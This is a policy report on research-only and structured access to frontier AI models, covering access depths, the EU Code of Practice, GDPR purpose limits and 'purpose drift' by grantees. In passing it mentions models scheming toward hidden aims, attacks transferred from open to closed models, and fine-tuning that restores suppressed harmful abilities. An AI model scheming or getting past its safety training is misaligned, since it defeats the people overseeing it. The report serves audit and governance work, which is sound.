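# Research-only access to frontier AI models and the problem of purpose drift

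## What access safety researchers get to frontier models

Research-only access to an AI model is permission to use it in ways the public cannot, but only for stated research. AI companies and some governments give this access, mostly to people who study how models fail and how someone might misuse them. This report covers access to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

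In December 2024, for example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, invited outside safety and security researchers to apply to test its next models before release. The invitation, *Early access for safety testing*, suggested that researchers build evaluations, which are tests for a dangerous ability or tendency, or controlled demonstrations of serious harm that an advanced model might cause without further safeguards. Its examples included a comparison of AI agents with human experts at AI research and development, and tests for scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim. OpenAI described the programme as an addition to its formal safety testing and red teaming (having people attack a model to find its faults). Applications closed on 10 January 2025.

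The announcement suggests topics to explore and rules nothing out, so any limit on what researchers did with their early access had to come from the terms of the grant. Some of the suggested work also has commercial uses. OpenAI listed "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to show the most it can do, among the subjects that needed more research. Testers need that skill to find dangerous abilities before release, but a company selling a product built on the model could use it too.

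### What a researcher can see and change

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers set by training, called weights, and code that combines them with an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on without the developer's involvement.

Most users never have the model's weights. They use the model through an API (application programming interface), where their program sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. The developer can log every request, cap the number of requests and cut off a user's access.

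An ordinary API hides most of what happens in between. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. It passes these lists through many layers, and the values that arise along the way are its activations. At the end it gives every possible next token a score, or logit. Software converts the scores into probabilities, usually by the rule

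p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the logit of token i and T is a setting called temperature. A low temperature makes the top-scoring token almost certain to come next, and a high one spreads the chances around. Researchers use "model internals" as a loose name for the weights, the activations and the other hidden quantities. Gradients belong here too: for a chosen measure of error, they give the effect that a small change in each weight would have on that error.

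Fine-tuning trains an existing model on further examples, using gradients to adjust its weights and reduce its error on them. A developer can offer this through an API without giving users the weights or gradients. The user uploads the examples, the developer runs the training, and the user then sends prompts to the altered copy.

Distillation requires even less access. The user collects a strong model's outputs and trains a second model on them, which gives the second model some of the first one's abilities. The user only needs to send and receive text, so even the shallowest form of access can leave them with a model they keep after that access ends.

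The usual words for depth of access come from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, match each depth to the methods it permits:

| Depth | What the researcher gets | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated search for inputs that cause failures |
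| Grey-box | Some internals, such as token probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the internals, run through an interface, with no copying of weights | Gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning, interpretability (working out the model's internal mechanisms) |
| White-box | Everything, including the weights | All of the above, plus copying the model |
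| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Tracing a fault back to the data or to a design decision |

Outside-the-box access can accompany any of the other kinds. Full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights to what de facto white-box access allows, so a company can in principle let someone study nearly everything about a model and still keep control of it. This requires a well-designed interface. Casper and colleagues warn that some outputs, such as the products of weights and activations, could let a user reconstruct the weights.

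### Structured access as a middle way

Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, gave the standard statement of the idea that developers can offer controlled access to a model instead of a copy in *Structured Access* (2022). The paper starts from a debate about "publication norms", or which AI research outputs to publish and which to hold back. Shevlane thought this question too narrow because a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

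Selective disclosure, or publishing only the harmless parts, works for facts because a state can reveal one number and conceal another, but it works badly for know-how. The same know-how has many applications, some of them harmful, and there is "no sweet spot" at which the recipient knows enough for the good uses only. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot prone to offensive replies. Its makers released the model without the last piece of code that produces text. Users either could not use it at all or found substitute code online and had the complete chatbot. A developer also cannot take information back after sharing it or stop a recipient from passing it on.

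Structured access therefore needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. A developer can build them into the software or into the procedure for admitting users. To keep a language model out of medical diagnosis, for instance, the developer could strip medical text from the training data, or vet applicants and turn away those who want it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls, which a user could remove by retraining or rebuilding the system. Both sets work best when the model stays on the developer's servers. For GPT-3, an early commercial language model, OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe (pulling keywords from a passage), those it disallowed (spam) and those it judged case by case (writing social media posts). OpenAI could also monitor traffic and block users who broke the rules.

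One objection is that this concentrates power in the developer, which also has something to sell. Shevlane replies that governments can regulate access decisions or hand them to other bodies. He also argues that giving everyone a copy does not distribute power in the relevant sense, because users become free to use the technology themselves without gaining a say over how others use it. These points are fair, but the developer makes the decisions until an outside body takes them over, and Shevlane grants that the GPT-3 arrangement had partly commercial motives.

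Much of what safety researchers want to do, inspecting and altering a model, is what the second set of controls exists to prevent. Shevlane suggests two ways around this. Researchers could upload an analysis tool for the developer to run and receive only the results. Or approved researchers could get deeper access after agreeing not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model.

### How much access the research needs

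Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to find out what researchers actually use. They first sorted the ways of interacting with a language model into five categories:

- Sampling: sending prompts automatically, seeing the logits and probabilities, choosing how the software picks each token.
- Fine-tuning: training further on worked examples, with an error measure of the researcher's own, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results.
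- Inspecting: reading weights, activations, gradients and embeddings, or running calculations on them.
- Modifying: changing weights or activations while the model runs, for example setting one part to zero to find out what the model can no longer do.
- "Meta" access: training data, snapshots from earlier in training, families of related models, and facts about the model's design.

De facto white-box access relies on the fact that researchers can modify or analyze a model's internals without seeing the numerical values in them. For example, a researcher may learn something by switching off part of the model, and can train a small classifier on its activations.

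Bucknall and Trager then coded 66 safety papers published since 2020. Of the 37 papers from private firms, 26 studied models that the firm had built. Only 1 of the 18 academic papers did so, while 10 used models with public weights and 5 used an API. Access also varied by subject. Five of the 15 evaluation papers used an API, but none of the 44 papers on interpretability or alignment (trying to make models behave as their users or makers intend) relied on an API alone. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning a model.

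These counts come from a sample that began with 30 papers from five AI organisations and grew by adding papers that cited them, so it over-represents researchers who already had good access. The counts also record only what researchers did with the access they had. The zero for APIs may mean that interpretability research cannot be done through an API, or only that no API in early 2023 offered the functions it needs.

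In twelve interviews, seven people, all academics, said that access determined which projects they took up. One described a lab dropping whole projects in favour of others. Eight complained about missing information on the models. In one published case, a researcher had attributed a model's behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method, and later learned that the model had never gone through it. Seven interviewees mentioned the study of abilities that appear only in the largest models, for which open models were then too weak. Evaluators were the most satisfied, since they mostly observe behaviour and can do that by sampling. For interpretability, one interviewee estimated that "you'd need everything". Interviewees disagreed about whether an interface could ever provide this without revealing the model's design.

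Bucknall and Trager therefore propose a principle of minimally sufficient access, under which each researcher gets the least access that the proposed project requires. They recommend a dedicated research API that offers output logits, fine-tuning, families of related models, fuller information about each model, and stable versions so that results can be reproduced later. Only researchers who had earned more trust would get access to the more sensitive functions.

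The principle of granting only the access a project needs is attractive, partly because it makes a company examine the project before deciding what access to give. But it limits only which functions researchers can use, and the same function can serve different purposes. A fine-tuning service adequate for studying why a model refuses requests may also be adequate for making it a better programmer. The principle also restricts very little when a legitimate project needs nearly full access, as some interpretability work does.

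### Why outputs alone fall short

Casper and colleagues argue that audits, meaning structured evaluations that look for risks, require more than observing a model's behaviour. Companies can easily refuse requests for deeper access by saying that behaviour tells testers what they need to know. But there are too many possible inputs to try, so a finite number of queries can reveal failures without ruling out others. An auditor who sees only outputs also cannot test a safety filter separately from the model behind it. Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't help much, because language models' explanations tend not to match the process that produced those decisions.

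White-box methods can reveal more about a model than black-box methods. An attacker with gradients can calculate which changes to an input bring the model closer to failing, while a black-box attacker has to search for them. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, came from running a white-box attack on an open model and transferring the result. Fine-tuning, sometimes on a small number of examples, can restore harmful abilities that safety training had only suppressed, so an auditor who can fine-tune learns what someone who stole the weights could learn.

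Interpretability is the more speculative part of the case. For example, sycophancy is a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. A black-box tester can compare the model's answers to self-described conservatives and liberals. With access to activations, the tester can test whether any classifier can recover the user's politics from the model's internal state. If none can, the model has nothing to pander to. This would be better evidence than any number of transcripts, but a classifier may fail just because it is weak. Casper and colleagues call such methods imperfect, and one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees was "fairly confident" that no interpretability programme of 2023 could support confident claims about safety.

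*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives evidence about the specific system under audit, works whatever the system's design, reflects how the system would behave in use, and carries less risk than deeper access. This does not contradict Casper and colleagues, since a minimum can be necessary without being enough. The remaining dispute is over when an auditor needs more, and the answer probably depends on what the audit is meant to find out. The case for fine-tuning and gradient access is strongest when auditors are searching for hidden dangerous abilities, while checking whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly may require less.

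Deeper access brings a risk of leaks, and Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. The technical safeguard is an interface that runs the auditor's code while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In one version, the auditor first writes tests against a mock model, then submits them to run on the real one. The physical safeguard is a secure research environment on the company's premises. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 300-odd inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. For legal safeguards, they look to financial auditing, which has confidentiality clauses, terms of engagement and rules on conflicts of interest.

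### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union has turned some of this into commitments. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement to follow a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

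The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories to include independent external evaluators in the full risk assessment, with exceptions such as when a model is no riskier than one already found acceptable. Evaluation teams must have adequate access, including to activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate", and the Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations.

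A separate measure covers models already on the market. Signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They must also give evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, often called "helpful-only" because it has not been trained to refuse requests. Signatories must publish the criteria they use to choose evaluators.

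A lot hangs on "appropriate". The glossary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, an English text of the Code, defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods that go beyond it. That leaves a company wide room. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to narrow it with three access levels, one for each of those standards:

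| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, chain of thought and the option of switching safety filters off | Minimal: system prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and control of sampling | Substantial: adds how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
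| AL3 | Adds full activations and gradients, and fine-tuning with a custom error measure | Comprehensive: adds full internal reports and a breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

The matching is Charnock and colleagues' own reading of the Code, and they say other readings are possible. The table also shows that deeper access is not always more dangerous. A helpful-only model with its filters off counts as black-box access, yet it would be more useful to someone planning a cyberattack than seeing the activations of a well-guarded model. The labels also vary between papers. Charnock and colleagues put ordinary fine-tuning under grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues' table allows it only from de facto white-box upwards. Readers therefore learn little from a company's announcement of "grey-box access" unless it lists the functions included.

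### What companies give

External evaluators get less access in practice than the proposals call for. Charnock and colleagues, writing in January 2026, report that these evaluators often get only black-box access and little technical information they can verify. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which is less time than even the lowest of the three levels calls for. No frontier company appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days, and no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

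Government bodies get more access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its American counterpart several versions of their safety classifiers and explained how these worked and where they were known to fail. OpenAI has also, at various times, let users fine-tune models on their own data and see token probabilities. Charnock and colleagues think their middle level of access is feasible for frontier companies now, because they consider it unlikely to pose significant security risks and expect existing technical and legal safeguards to handle the remaining risk.

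For researchers outside formal evaluations, the Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers* compares seven companies as of mid-2025:

| Company | Deepest access listed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Employee-level access for one outside researcher |
| OpenAI | Public API for fine-tuning by reinforcement learning |
| Google DeepMind | Weights of Gemma 3, a model below the frontier |
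| xAI | Weights of Grok-1, also below the frontier |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI | Weights of their frontier models, open to anyone |

Anthropic and OpenAI also ran programmes that gave safety researchers about $1,000 in free API credit under the standard usage policies. The credit lowered the cost of research but did not give researchers deeper access to the models.

The researcher with employee-level access was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation. The Future of Life Institute does not specify which model internals he could access, and a personal arrangement is compatible with the absence of any white-box pilot for evaluators. It suggests that the deepest access at a closed company went to an individual the company trusted, rather than through a standing scheme with published criteria. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model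 Access Decisions*, had complained that companies across the industry decided who got what access in ways that were "ad hoc, opaque", and short of evidence. OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so there is no research-only tier that someone could use for other purposes, although a licence may still set conditions.

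### A tier for vetted purposes

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, September 2026) proposes making purpose a condition of access and divides AI systems into three tiers. Tier 1, for learning, contains deliberately limited systems that anyone may use anonymously. Tier 2, for exploration, covers research and development, with registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Tier 3 contains frontier systems and is open only to "vetted organizations and purposes", with all use logged and all access revocable. Auditors and red-teamers get structured access to Tiers 2 and 3. Regulators or a standards body would run the scheme, whereas the developer normally runs Shevlane's.

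A system's tier is the highest that any of four measures indicates:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

The measures are capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in the system's field, and an indicator that combines declared usage with demonstrated safety. Because the rule uses the highest of these measures, purpose can raise a system's tier but not lower it. A tutoring system declared for classroom use would still be in Tier 3 if it could run for long periods with authority to act on its own.

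"Declared usage" here means the purpose for which the developer offers the system, and the regulator audits the developer's declaration. Whoever vets an application for Tier 3 considers the user's purpose separately. The formal model caps the breadth of access, X, by a function of the same four measures, X ≤ B(C, A, D, S), none of which describes what a particular user intends or later does. Toh and Jain provide for logs and revocation but give no test for deciding from the logs whether an organisation vetted for one purpose has moved on to another. The proposal has not been implemented, so there is no record of how such vetting would work in practice.

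### What the access may be used for

These schemes set out in some detail who may see what, but give much less detail on what a researcher may then do with it. Several do cover purpose, mostly when deciding whom to admit. Shevlane's use controls cover purpose by name, and include monitoring users and cutting off those who break the rules. However, Shevlane was worried about harmful purposes such as spam and disinformation, and the chapter expressly leaves out licences and other legal methods. Bucknall and Trager would have a board, independent of the company's own research, weigh each project, and they admit that someone would first have to define "research". Kembery and Reed want companies to assess how each group of users is likely to use each kind of access, and to commit in advance to the conditions for granting and revoking it.

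Once a researcher has access, the safeguards are mainly meant to prevent leaks and misuse. Casper and colleagues come closest to a purpose limit when they cite US securities enforcement, which stops auditors from using a client's financial information for personal gain. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails, expiring accounts and access limited to what the task requires. They also note that an evaluator who works for several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, which they treat as a risk to security and intellectual property.

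The clearest purpose limit in these documents applies to the companies. Signatories to the European Commission's Code may use the results of outside evaluators' post-market tests only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train their models on the test inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission. Evaluators are protected from retaliation if they do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and if they follow the company's disclosure procedure. These conditions do not forbid evaluators from applying what they learn to a commercial product or using it to make another model more capable.

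Suppose a researcher gets fine-tuning access to study refusals, finds a training method that also makes the model better at writing code, and takes the method to a start-up. The decision to admit the researcher was sound, the logs record only approved operations, and the weights never left the AI company. A confidentiality agreement would cover this only if the method counted as the company's secret, and none of the schemes includes a test for whether the researcher has broken the terms of access.

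## What counts as purpose drift

Purpose drift is the use of properly granted access, or of something made with it, for a purpose the grant does not cover. It can happen suddenly or gradually. The grantor, usually an AI company and sometimes a public body, gives the access, and the grantee receives it. Their agreement contains a purpose limit, a rule that allows only certain purposes or forbids certain ones. A derivative is anything made with the access that remains usable after the access ends, such as a fine-tuned model, saved outputs, a dataset or a method.

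By this definition, the researcher who took a training method to a start-up drifted only if the purpose limit covered methods. If it covered only use of the model itself, the researcher kept to the terms, even if the company was unhappy. Whether a use counts as drift does not depend on whether it is harmful or beneficial.

Other things can go wrong with access, and they need different remedies. An outsider who steals a model's weights never had a grant, so there was no agreed purpose to depart from, and the remedy is better security. A grantee who leaves confidential outputs on a public server has exposed them, but nobody has yet put them to a new use. A start-up that openly builds a product with research access from the first day is in plain breach. One look at its work would show the grantor as much, whereas drift is harder to catch because the early checks find nothing wrong. (An applicant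 who hides such a plan gets in by deception, so the access was never properly granted.)

The grantor and grantee can also agree to change the purpose. The new use is then within the amended grant, but third parties, such as a charity that funded the research, may still have reason to complain.

### Function creep

Purpose drift has an older relative in the study of surveillance and technology law, where "function creep" means the growth of a system beyond its original purpose. Hundreds of publications a year use the term, according to the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". Taking the parts one at a time:

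- A data-processing system is the thing that changes, for example a police DNA database.
- Its proper activity is what it is supposed to do. Without some such norm, there would be change but no creep.
- A transformative change is one of kind. A DNA database that takes in more offenders has grown, while one that police begin to search for suspects' relatives does something new.
- The change is imperceptible because each step looks like a continuation of the last, so a change of kind passes for more of the same.
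- It is "therewith contestable" because nobody acknowledged the change, and so nobody held the discussion that it called for.

In an earlier version of *The Concept of Function Creep*, Koops uses this last part to distinguish creep from innovation. Both may bring a new function, but people who complain of creep object both to the function and to the lack of discussion.

Purpose drift is narrower than function creep because it requires a grant of access. It is also broader because it includes changes that anyone can notice, such as a sudden sale, and changes of use that leave the system itself unchanged. For example, someone who stops using a model to study deception and starts using it to write advertisements does not alter its weights.

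Koops adds an explanation of how honest people end up violating the terms of their access. Suppose a team gets access to test whether a model can find security flaws in software. It writes a program that lets the model search large bodies of code, since a clumsy setup would understate the danger. It then improves the program to get a fair estimate of the model's best performance. A partner offers some real code, which makes the test more realistic, and later offers to pay for the results. Each step is small, but the team ends up using research access to run a security business.

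*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes a change that the idea of function creep misses, in which a system keeps its official purpose and overall role but shifts towards one side of that role. The equivalent for research access would be a project still filed under "safety" after most of the work has moved to improving the model's performance. This is purpose drift only if the grant is specific enough to exclude the new work. A grant for "AI safety research" may not be, so a grantee's work could change a great deal and still fall within it. This is partly because safety work and capability work overlap, and partly because the meaning of "safety" has broadened. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the term as used in AI has come to include both less severe harms and new kinds of harm.

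### Is repurposing the normal case?

Arif Kornweitz argues in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, that companies build algorithmic systems to be repurposed. A system that controls who enters a workplace can also track attendance or check whether workers are wearing face masks. Kornweitz calls function creep "the modus operandi of any algorithmic system" and thinks that treating it as an anomaly credits designers with control they never had.

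The essay's main case involves no new use of data, but the possibility of one put aid workers in danger. The UN World Food Programme, which held biometric data on people receiving food aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector. The programme said that Palantir had no access to the recipients' data. Red Crescent workers in Syria still feared retribution from the Assad government, because the partnership suggested that they might be supplying data to American agencies.

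Kornweitz also argues that dominant interests decide what a system's purpose is. Repurposing can expose those interests. For example, one research team compared the health risk scores that an algorithm gave to patients who identified themselves as Black and as white. The algorithm did not use race as a variable, but the team found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients because it used health spending as a substitute for health needs.

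Much of this applies to frontier models, which developers design for as many tasks as possible. Repurposing is common, but that is no reason not to limit it. A research grant also has a purpose that two parties have agreed on, which many of Kornweitz's systems lack. The Palantir case does show a limit of any definition based on use, because people had reason to be afraid even though there was no drift.

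Who sets the purpose is a harder question. An AI company normally drafts the terms of its own access programme, and could make them so narrow that an embarrassing discovery counts as a breach. Under such terms, a researcher admitted to study the efficiency of that health algorithm might not have been allowed to look into race.

### Purpose limits in EU data law

The most developed legal rules on changes of purpose are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. They cover model access only where personal data is involved, but they show what a purpose limit needs to work. They apply in three steps.

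1. An organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", in the words of Article 5(1)(b), which *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) sets out. It has to settle those purposes by the time it collects the data.
2. If it later wants to use the data for something else, the new purpose must not be incompatible with the old one. Unless the people concerned consent or a law provides for the new use, Article 6(4) requires the organisation to consider five things: any link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption.
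3. If the new purpose is scientific research, Article 5(1)(b) treats it as compatible, provided the organisation adopts the safeguards that Article 89(1) requires.

The second step is common in machine learning. Funta and Kohlenz point out in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies rarely collect transaction histories or loyalty-card data to train models, but often want to reuse them for that later. A shop that uses such data to forecast demand for milk would probably pass the test. If it used the data to predict its customers' health and sold the predictions to insurers, it would probably fail on every factor except perhaps safeguards.

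The organisation that wants to reuse the data applies the test itself, which the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier consider a serious weakness. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024), they call the criteria "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary" and note that consent, which people often give under pressure, removes the need for any test.

Article 89 also lets EU or national law restrict people's rights to see their data, correct it or object to its use where those rights would seriously impair the research. Under Article 89(4), if the same processing also serves another purpose, these exceptions apply only to the research purpose.

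The presumption of compatibility applies only when someone wants to do research with data collected for another purpose. Someone who holds research data and wants to sell a product based on it must pass the ordinary test. Research-only access to AI models raises mostly this second kind of change.

### What counts as research

The meaning of "research" therefore matters. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on what counts. EDPB (2026) lists six factors: a methodical approach, adherence to ethical standards, verifiability and transparency, autonomy and independence, the objectives of the research, and its potential to add to knowledge or apply it in new ways. Work that meets all six is presumed to be research, and anyone whose work does not must justify calling it research.

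None of the factors excludes business. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EDPB Guidelines on processing personal data for scientific research* (2026), a pharmaceutical company's clinical trial can qualify, while a retailer's analysis of its sales to plan its marketing clearly does not. The draft is stricter about how precisely researchers must describe their aims. When people consent to future studies whose details are still unknown, the researchers have to name a field, such as medical research in oncology, because "scientific research purposes" is not specific enough. "AI safety research", as a company's stated purpose for granting access, is about as vague as the wording the Board rejects.

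The EU may soon add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR. The European Commission proposed one in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would include technological development and demonstration, and would allow research to serve a commercial interest as well. Wyber (2026) reports in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal have tabled opposing versions. Aura Salla's follows the OECD's template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand's drops the sentence on commercial interests and confines research to autonomous work in the public interest. Some amendments would confirm that developing and testing AI systems can be research, and others would exclude AI development.

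The member states settled their position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The definition was still open to negotiation on 27 November, when Science Europe, in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, asked for one based on the nature and methods of the work rather than its expected applications. If something like the Commission's text becomes law, the words "scientific research only" in an access agreement could plausibly cover a good deal of product development, and a grantor who wants to exclude such work would have to say so.

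### Models made only for research

Article 2(6) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions.

The Act mostly does not apply to a company building an ordinary product until the product is released, so the research exemption matters most for models that people already use only for science. The word "sole" makes the exemption narrow. A model that a laboratory built both for research and to run its customer service would not qualify.

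If the laboratory later sells its research model, the exemption ends and the Act applies as it would to any other product. The same happens if the laboratory supplies the model free of charge in the course of a commercial activity, because that also puts it on the market. The laboratory's obligations then depend on the product. The provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A system for a use the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, must go through a conformity assessment.

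The sale itself is lawful under the Act, and the new purpose need not match the old one. Providers of high-risk systems must document the original purpose for collecting any personal data in the training set, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, writing before the final text came out, object that this duty requires transparency about the original purpose, not compatibility with it. When the purpose changes, the Act starts to regulate the product, but it gives the original grantor no remedy if the laboratory had promised to do only research.

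### Attaching the purpose to the model

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to close this gap by making a purpose limit apply to the model no matter who holds it. They imagine a university hospital that trains a model to detect depression from speech, using voice recordings of psychiatric patients who volunteered to help improve diagnosis. The hospital then sells the model to an insurance company, which uses it on callers to its hotline. Their argument has five premises.

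1. *A trained model gives its owner power over people who never supplied any data.* The hospital's model can estimate the mental health of anyone whose voice someone can record. In Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's view this is already a risk before anyone uses the model on a particular person, and the risk is greater the less public control there is over possible uses.
2. *Data protection law loses track of the purpose during training.* The GDPR does not cover anonymous data. With suitable privacy techniques the weights can be anonymous even though the recordings were not, and the hospital can then sell them freely. The law applies again when the insurer analyses a caller, but by then nothing ties the insurer to the purpose for which patients gave their recordings.
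3. *Individual rights come too late to help.* The insurer needs a legal basis to analyse callers and will ask for their consent. People who need insurance have little choice but to give it.
4. *The patients have a stake in what happens to the model.* They gave their recordings for medical research and could reasonably expect the result to stay there. If models regularly end up elsewhere, fewer people will volunteer.
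5. *The AI Act does not fill the gap.* It does not cover the training phase and, as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier put it on their project page, reuse of a model plays no part in its assessment of risk.

Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff conclude that a model should be trained, used and transferred only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone who trains a model on a dataset, even an anonymous one, would have to prove what purpose it was collected for and keep to that purpose. Developers would assess in advance how others might reuse a model. If they found a high-risk reuse, they would register the model with an authority, which could forbid publication of the weights and require "hosted access" through an API. In a June 2025 talk, *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff, 2025), given after the AI Act had become law, they still described such reuse as outside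 both the GDPR and the Act.

The second premise is true of only some models. The GDPR still applies to a model that reveals enough about the people in its training data to count as personal data. The gap is therefore widest for models whose makers protected privacy well, which is an awkward result for the law but supports the argument.

The conclusion is harder to apply to general-purpose models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that the developer of a task-specific system starts with a task and expresses it in the training data, whereas developers of general-purpose models have no specific task in mind. *AI Model Registries* (2024) similarly points out that registries of medical devices and pesticides record the intended use of each product, but developers train a language model to predict the next word and people use it to write long texts.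 A rule that ties use to the purposes behind the data would forbid almost every use of a model trained on much of the public web, or almost none if matching any one of those countless purposes were enough.

The rule fits derivatives of a frontier model better. A model that a grantee has fine-tuned under a research grant has a stated purpose, whatever the purpose of the base model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's idea could apply to that derivative and bind anyone who receives it. An ordinary contract usually cannot, because it binds only its parties.

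An older objection from defenders of big data is that machine learning exists to find patterns nobody expected, so it makes little sense to fix its purpose beforehand. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that they would restrict only what people do with the finished model, and that volunteers who trust this limit will supply more data. This is a good answer for exploratory research, but a weaker one for useful applications found by accident. If the hospital's model turned out to help a crisis line decide which callers needed urgent attention, the rule, read strictly, would forbid that use too.

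A looser reading would allow the crisis line, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier do not consistently apply the strict one. The German version of their argument, *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (2024), requires only that the model's purposes be compatible with those of the data, a standard they find too weak in the GDPR. Their proposal improves on the GDPR mainly by having a public authority supervise judgements of compatibility, but the authority would still rely on developers' own assessments to identify risky models.

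### Four carriers of drift

Purpose drift can occur through the grantee's use, a derivative, a change in the grantee organisation, or the grantor. A grantor could achieve more by cutting off access in some of these cases than in others.

| Carrier | How drift happens | Effect of cutting off access |
|---|---|---|
| The grantee's use | A researcher with live access begins to use it for something else | Stops the drift |
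| A derivative | A fine-tuned model, dataset or method made under the grant goes into other work | None on copies the grantee already holds |
| The grantee organisation | A non-profit turns into a business, or a business buys it, and the same access serves new aims | Stops new use, but the organisation keeps its derivatives |
| The grantor | The company turns the programme, or what testers produced in it, to its own ends | None on results the company already holds |

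A change in the grantee organisation is not in itself drift, since a non-profit that becomes a company may continue exactly the same research. But the people who made the original promises may leave, and their successors may read the terms differently. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier warn that companies formed through mergers or acquisitions can reuse a model years later. Requiring fresh approval after a change of ownership would at least make someone check whether the purpose had changed.

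The company granting access can also drift, because a grant can limit both sides. Outside testers often work for little or no pay on the understanding that their findings will make a model safer. If the company has accepted that as a limit on its own use of the findings, using them for another purpose is drift. If it has accepted no limit, the testers may feel exploited, but the company has not drifted.

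### Four invented cases

**A safety test suite later sold.** A non-profit gets early access to a model "for safety research", writes a suite of tests for dangerous biological knowledge, and two years later sells the suite to AI companies. Selling this derivative is not drift as long as the buyers use it to measure danger, because that is still the purpose of the grant and only the funding has changed. If the grant had said "non-commercial safety research", the first sale would have been drift. Marketing the suite to developers as training material would also be drift, because questions that reveal an ability can also help teach it.

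Purpose drift can happen through a derivative of the original model. Suppose a university laboratory with research-only access fine-tunes a model to study deception. One checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, happens to be good at planning long tasks, and a spin-off company builds a scheduling assistant on it. The drift occurs when the laboratory hands over the checkpoint for that use. The spin-off may never have signed the grant, so the grantor's contract claim would probably be against the laboratory. Complying with the AI Act would make the assistant a lawful product but wouldn't cure the breach. If the laboratory had fine-tuned through an API, the checkpoint would have stayed on the developer's servers, where the developer could notice a stream of scheduling requests to a research model and block them.

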